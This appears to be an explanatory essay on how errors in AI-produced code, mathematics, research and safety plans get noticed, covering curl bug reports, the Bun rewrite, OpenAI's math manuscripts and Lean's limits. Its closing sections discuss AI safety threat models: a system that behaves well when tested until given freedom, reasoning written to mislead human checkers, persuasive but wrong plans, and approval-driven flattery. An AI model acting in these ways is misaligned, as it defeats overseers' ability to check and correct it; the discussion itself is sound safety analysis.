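At first, AI mostly wasted the project's time. People sent in so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Even then, AI tools could sometimes find flaws that other tools had missed, Stenberg said in a talk described in Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk stopped being a problem in March, although almost every report now involves AI. By late May the project was receiving more than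 one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

The project sorts the reports into vulnerabilities (errors that an attacker could exploit), ordinary bugs and false alarms. Attackers search for triggers that never occur in normal use, so a long record of normal use offers little protection against them.

In one batch of 45 findings from AI, Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. About 91 per cent of the findings were real errors, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities, a share Stenberg says is below the average for reports in 2026.

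Other reviews also found few vulnerabilities. In June a security engineer spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The project had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, but a scan of curl with Mythos in May found a single vulnerability, of low impact, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). Earlier scans with other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to a summary of Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

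The errors found in curl could support either view of latent errors. By reading the code, AI tools found hundreds of errors that use on billions of installations had not exposed, although some may have been recent. But most were apparently minor, as one would expect if use had already revealed the errors that often cause trouble. It is less clear what the "ordinary bugs" might do in unusual conditions.

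AI may be worse at reviewing code that a similar model wrote, because both could make the same mistake. Parris also asked a language model to apply his checks to three files in which his scanner had reported between 26 and 34 findings each. The model reported six in one file and none in the other two. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, so this doesn't show how many real errors the model missed.

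People still have to judge the reports and fix the errors. On 12 June, eighteen curl vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and "the flood keeps coming". If reports arrive faster than people can deal with them, better detection lengthens the queue, and serious errors may take longer to fix.

### A million lines in eleven days

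AI had more code to review when Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. The old version had about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes released the same memory twice or forgot to release it, often in code that ran only after something else had gone wrong. The new version is in Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

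In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. He describes this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He has an interest in the translation's success because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

A million new lines were too many for anyone to read closely in that time. Sumner relied partly on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. He also had at least two more copies of Claude review each piece of code. These reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code released memory that another part of the program would later use and release again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake before Sumner merged the new version.

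The tests could check the new Bun's results only in the conditions they covered, and a faithful translation also copies any logic mistakes that the old tests had missed. Rust helps most with memory mistakes, because its compiler checks every branch of the program, including error handlers that rarely run. This protection is weaker in code that programmers mark as "unsafe". The first Rust version contained some unsafe code, which Sumner's team planned to reduce later.

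Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has run on the new Rust version since 17 June. Three weeks later, Sumner wrote that, apart from a slightly faster start, "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the new version in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. The first stable release for everyone else came out by mid-September.

If a million people used Claude Code for an hour a day in those three weeks, they would have run the new version for about 2,400 years in total. That is enough to expose almost any error that crashes one copy once a century. But every copy ran the same application, which probably uses only some of Bun's features, so the other features were used much less in that time. Users also wouldn't have noticed any remaining errors that failed silently. A better test would be to compare how many errors people report in the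 old and new versions after similar use.

A rewritten program also needs the fixes that its original receives later. In a November 2026 post that Willison quotes, Stenberg looked at attempts by AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust. In the roughly three weeks the agents were working, the curl project fixed about 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and none of the rewrites included the 200 fixes. Somebody has to correct the same errors in each rewrite, so if AI makes rewrites easy to produce, a fix may take longer to reach every copy that needs it.

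## What happens to errors in science and analysis produced by AI?

A faulty program can reveal its error by crashing, but a proof, a study or a policy paper doesn't run, so people find an error in it only by checking it against something else. How soon they can do that depends on the kind of work. A computer can check some mathematical proofs at once, while an experiment may take months. Advice on public policy may never get a fair test, and nobody can fully test a method for keeping very powerful AI safe until that AI exists.

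### 722 manuscripts

Some mathematical results are easy to check, whoever produced them. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about functions built from polynomials. The counterexample is an explicit formula, which anyone can test. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that others verified it with proof-checking software within a day.

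Most proofs are long arguments. Mathematicians can check a proof by "formalising" it, which means translating it into a language such as Lean, where definitions, statements and proofs are written so precisely that a small program can check every step.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

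The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error broke the argument in one, and the other two used a construction that failed for the same reason. It also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Press reports differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

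The same model had therefore already built two results on a faulty argument, which spread the error without exposing it. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised by this and thought OpenAI should have announced the formalised manuscripts first.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but like a retraction rate, this counts only the errors that somebody found and acted on. Closer checks of a few papers found many more errors. OSVerify is a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that the system found significant mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints its developers tested, which were apparently from the October release. Human experts confirmed the mistakes,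 and the main conclusions survived once the proofs had been revised.

OSVerify's developers ran this test themselves, on papers that claimed to solve central problems, so the other manuscripts may be better or worse. If they are similar, errors are very common but usually repairable. Andrew Sutherland of MIT similarly told Scientific American that most of the results would probably turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

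It may take a long time to find the remaining errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Even for a famous problem, *q* (the chance that somebody recognises the error) will be low if hardly anyone can follow the argument.

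People are starting to reuse the results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) collects new techniques from 38 of the families. Xie corrects some statements but doesn't certify the proofs. If 2 per cent of unchecked results are wrong and a new proof relies on twenty of them, the chance that all twenty are right is about 67 per cent (0.98^20).

### What a Lean proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the statement almost certainly follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Lean doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

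Suppose the waterworks wants a proof that the town will never run short of water, and an AI system writes this:

```lean
theorem never_short (water demand : Nat) :
    0 ≤ water - demand := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the theorem. But `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero upwards, and Lean defines subtraction on it so that 3 − 5 is 0, so the theorem would still be true if the town needed a thousand times as much water as it had.

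Real mistakes of this kind are harder to see. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorem statements from a leading journal, which the researchers translated into Lean and reviewed individually by hand. AI systems then audited the files and found that 11 of the 50 translations were wrong. For another seven, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed the problems before releasing the dataset. By October 2026, FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslated statements.

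The definitions can also be wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an early draft that was supposed to prove that a certain quantity equals a certain expression. The draft defined the quantity as that expression, so there was nothing left to prove. Another early draft assumed properties it was supposed to establish.

Such problems matter for some of the most prominent results. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

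Still, formalising a proof leaves much less for people to check. They have to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which Lean can list, but not the 230,000 lines of reasoning. Mathematicians could still miss something in the parts they read.

Other kinds of computer check guarantee less. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (Zheng, 2026) examines a proof published in a mathematics journal in 2025 that relied on calculations in MATLAB, an ordinary programming language. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof. The theorem may well be true, but the published calculations don't prove it. Readers who trusted the result because a computer had checked it would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

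Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

### Six days of AI research

In experimental science, a computer can rerun the analysis but can't confirm that the conclusion follows from it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model designed for tables of data receives data unlike what it expects.

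Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to spot mistakes.

The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with almost no human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

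The reviewers mainly criticized the agents' reasoning. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then gave them up too quickly. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The agents also caught some errors themselves. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the main finding of the paper on tables, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The agents supplied code to reproduce their results, and anybody who reran it would presumably get the same numbers, but the conclusion would still be overstated. Thomas Herndon found the problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's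 economics paper because he couldn't reproduce its figures, but these errors would not have been found that way.

### Would anyone else have noticed?

The study didn't test whether a reader without the authors' expertise would have seen the problems. Both papers were badly written and exceeded the page limit, so other AI researchers would probably have been suspicious. But a manager might only want to know whether to pay for more work on detecting unusual data from a model's internal signals. She could read the agent's conclusion, see that the code works and cancel the project.

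She might never find out that this was a mistake. If the paper had wrongly claimed that a detector worked, somebody would probably have built it and found within months that it didn't. A wrong claim that nothing works gives people a reason to stop trying, so it may stay hidden, like a lender's wrong refusals.

She could ask another AI system to review the paper. The agents did this, and their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with a long list of minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

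These AI reviews would have helped a manager who took them seriously. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

Ordinary peer review is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. AI makes this problem worse because it can produce papers with little effort. If a flawed paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, somebody who submits twenty of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rejections.

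The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, but newer models may do better. If they do, the remaining errors will probably be harder to recognise, since many of the signs that revealed the problems in these papers were quite crude.

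### Advice that never gets a fair test

Errors in policy advice may stay hidden even after the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system predicts that a lower speed limit will cut a town's road accidents by 10 per cent. The town has about 40 accidents a year, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about six. The predicted fall of four would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

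The town would need about nineteen years of records before the change and nineteen after it to distinguish 40 accidents a year from 36 with reasonable confidence. Everything else that affects accidents would also have to stay the same over that time, which is hard to imagine. If the advice was wrong and the speed limit made no difference, the town would be unlikely to learn this from its own experience.

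A deliberate test would be much quicker. Twenty of forty similar towns, chosen at random, could lower their limits. If the advice was right, those twenty would have about 720 accidents a year in total, and the other twenty about 800. One year would be just about enough to see the difference.

Many policies are hard to test like this. For example, a country can't easily try two levels of public debt at once. Checking the analysis is then more useful than waiting for the result. AI could make such checks cheaper, as it did in Zheng's audit, but they require access to the data and may not settle disputes about what to compare, such as the one over Reinhart and Rogoff's paper.

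### Safety research for AI that doesn't exist yet

An AI company can test a safety method on the systems it has today. But it would have to build a much more powerful system to find out whether the method works on that system, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

Some AI safety researchers think the worst errors will go unnoticed until they can't be corrected. In their argument, a company first develops AI that can do research about as well as people can. The company asks it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI's plan has a subtle flaw, even though the AI isn't plotting against anyone. The company's researchers don't understand the problem well enough to find the flaw, so the plan looks good to them. They build the more powerful system and rely on the plan to control it, and nobody recognises the mistake until it is too late.

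On this view, some obvious precautions may not help. If the researchers ask the AI to look for flaws in its own plan, or to show that the plan will work, it might produce an argument that satisfies them instead of solving the problem, because that is easier. Training AI on people's approval, which probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, could make this worse. Testing whether the AI is deceiving anyone may not be enough either, because an honest AI can still be wrong.

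In this scenario, the research AI makes an ordinary mistake, with no motive behind it, that produces a system that may have a motive to resist correction. So even if ordinary mistakes are usually easier to correct than deception, a mistake in safety research could lead to a failure that people can't correct.

Another researcher who shares this worry says current AI is very good at tasks where it can learn from reliable feedback and much worse at other tasks. People try it on cases they can check, are impressed, and assume it does equally well on the rest. A programmer may find out within hours that a new coding tool fails on harder tasks, but as the tools improve, finding out could take months or years. This researcher would much rather have AI that admits it doesn't know than AI that gives a convincing wrong answer, and supports work on making AI less prone to such answers even though this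 would probably speed up AI development overall.

### If the AI is that unreliable, why is it dangerous?

One objection is that an AI system prone to convincing mistakes should be bad at every kind of research, including research on building more powerful AI, so the dangerous system would never be built.

People can test the two kinds of idea in different ways. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 ideas for making AI more capable, and only 20 work. The company can try each one, measure the result, and keep those 20.

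Suppose that it also proposes 1,000 ideas for making superintelligence safe, and again only 20 would work. The company can't try them, so it asks experts to judge them. The experts approve 90 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones, which gives 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones. About 84 per cent of the approved ideas are therefore bad. The AI is equally unreliable in both cases, but only the first kind of research makes steady progress.

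These figures are invented, and tests of capability are imperfect too, since an idea can improve today's results and cause problems later. But the example shows why better AI might not help both kinds of research equally.

Critics of the argument also point out that a flawed plan may not be the cause of the disaster. If companies would build superintelligence anyway, it makes little difference whether their AI gives them a bad plan or says it has none. Convincing errors matter most if companies would have stopped without a plan that looked sound.

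### Are the flaws really so hard to find?

The argument relies on three assumptions. The first is that experts can't reliably recognise a bad plan.

Recent experience in mathematics gives this some support. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts found that only two were correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI at first thought one of its attempts was probably correct, then reassessed it after criticism. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the project showed how difficult such proofs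 can be to check. The AI systems made mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make.

Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in 12 rounds of review, but OSVerify then found one. This is a single example, chosen by people with an interest in OSVerify, but it shows that several strong models can miss the same mistake.

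Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but nobody has an equally clear standard for showing that a superintelligent system will be safe. However, the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study easily recognised bad research, and the AI reviewers found many of the same problems. Parts of a safety plan might also be provable or testable by experiment, so people would have to take less on trust. The assumption is therefore plausible for the hardest parts of the problem but doubtful for the rest.

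### Would earlier use reveal the flaw?

The second assumption is that nothing will expose the flaw before the company relies on the plan. This seems too strong as a general rule. If AI improves gradually, many flaws should show up in weaker systems first, as Rohin Shah expects.

However, some flaws may appear only once a system is capable enough to trigger them. Suppose a method relies on people checking an AI system's reasoning, and it fails once the system can write reasoning that misleads them. Earlier systems can't trigger this failure, so the method's good record with them is weak evidence that it will work on the first system that can.

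Some of the argument's critics reply that a company needn't go straight from human-level AI to superintelligence. It could use its AI to develop slightly more capable systems that it has good reason to trust, and let those systems take over the safety work. Each step would be small enough to judge. This is more hopeful, but people would rely more on the AI's judgment with each step, and an early mistake could affect all the later ones.

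Earlier systems might also find convincing evidence that building superintelligence is dangerous. If people believed this evidence, they might slow down even without finding the flaw in any particular plan.

### Can the first use be reversed?

The third assumption is that people can't undo the first real use of a flawed plan. Whether this is true depends on how the company starts using a new system. It could run the system in isolation, give it limited tasks, monitor it and keep the ability to switch it off. If the system misbehaves early or clumsily, the company can stop it and try another method.

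The assumption is more convincing if the system can tell that it is being tested and behaves well until it has more freedom, because a trial will then go smoothly whether or not the plan works. It is also more likely to hold if companies are racing each other, since a careful trial takes time.

The most dangerous errors would have to satisfy all three assumptions. They would be hard for experts to recognise, have no effect in weaker systems, and take effect only when people could no longer intervene. There may be few such errors, but we could learn very little about their number from a list of flaws found in today's systems, because people find those flaws with methods that would miss these errors.

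### What a measurable target adds

Giving AI safety research a measurable target can make it easier to check. Kirgis and colleagues mention experiments in which AI agents did better than human experts at making small language models train more efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. The second task is relevant to safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

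In these experiments, a program scored each attempt, so an idea that failed got a low score, however persuasive the explanation. The agents could then discard it and try again. The open-ended projects had no such score, and when the AI reviewers called the research weak, the agents could narrow their claims and carry on.

Even a good score can be the result of chance. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, and chance typically moves each score by about one point. The best of them will look like an improvement of about 2.5 points. Testing that change again on fresh data should show that it does nothing, so this error is easy to expose if somebody keeps some data aside.

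It is harder to know whether the target represents the real problem. A weak model supervising a stronger one stands in for people supervising superintelligence, much as the Lean theorem about whole numbers stood in for the town's water supply. The score can show within hours whether a method works for those two models, but it would be just as high if people and superintelligence differed from them in some important way.
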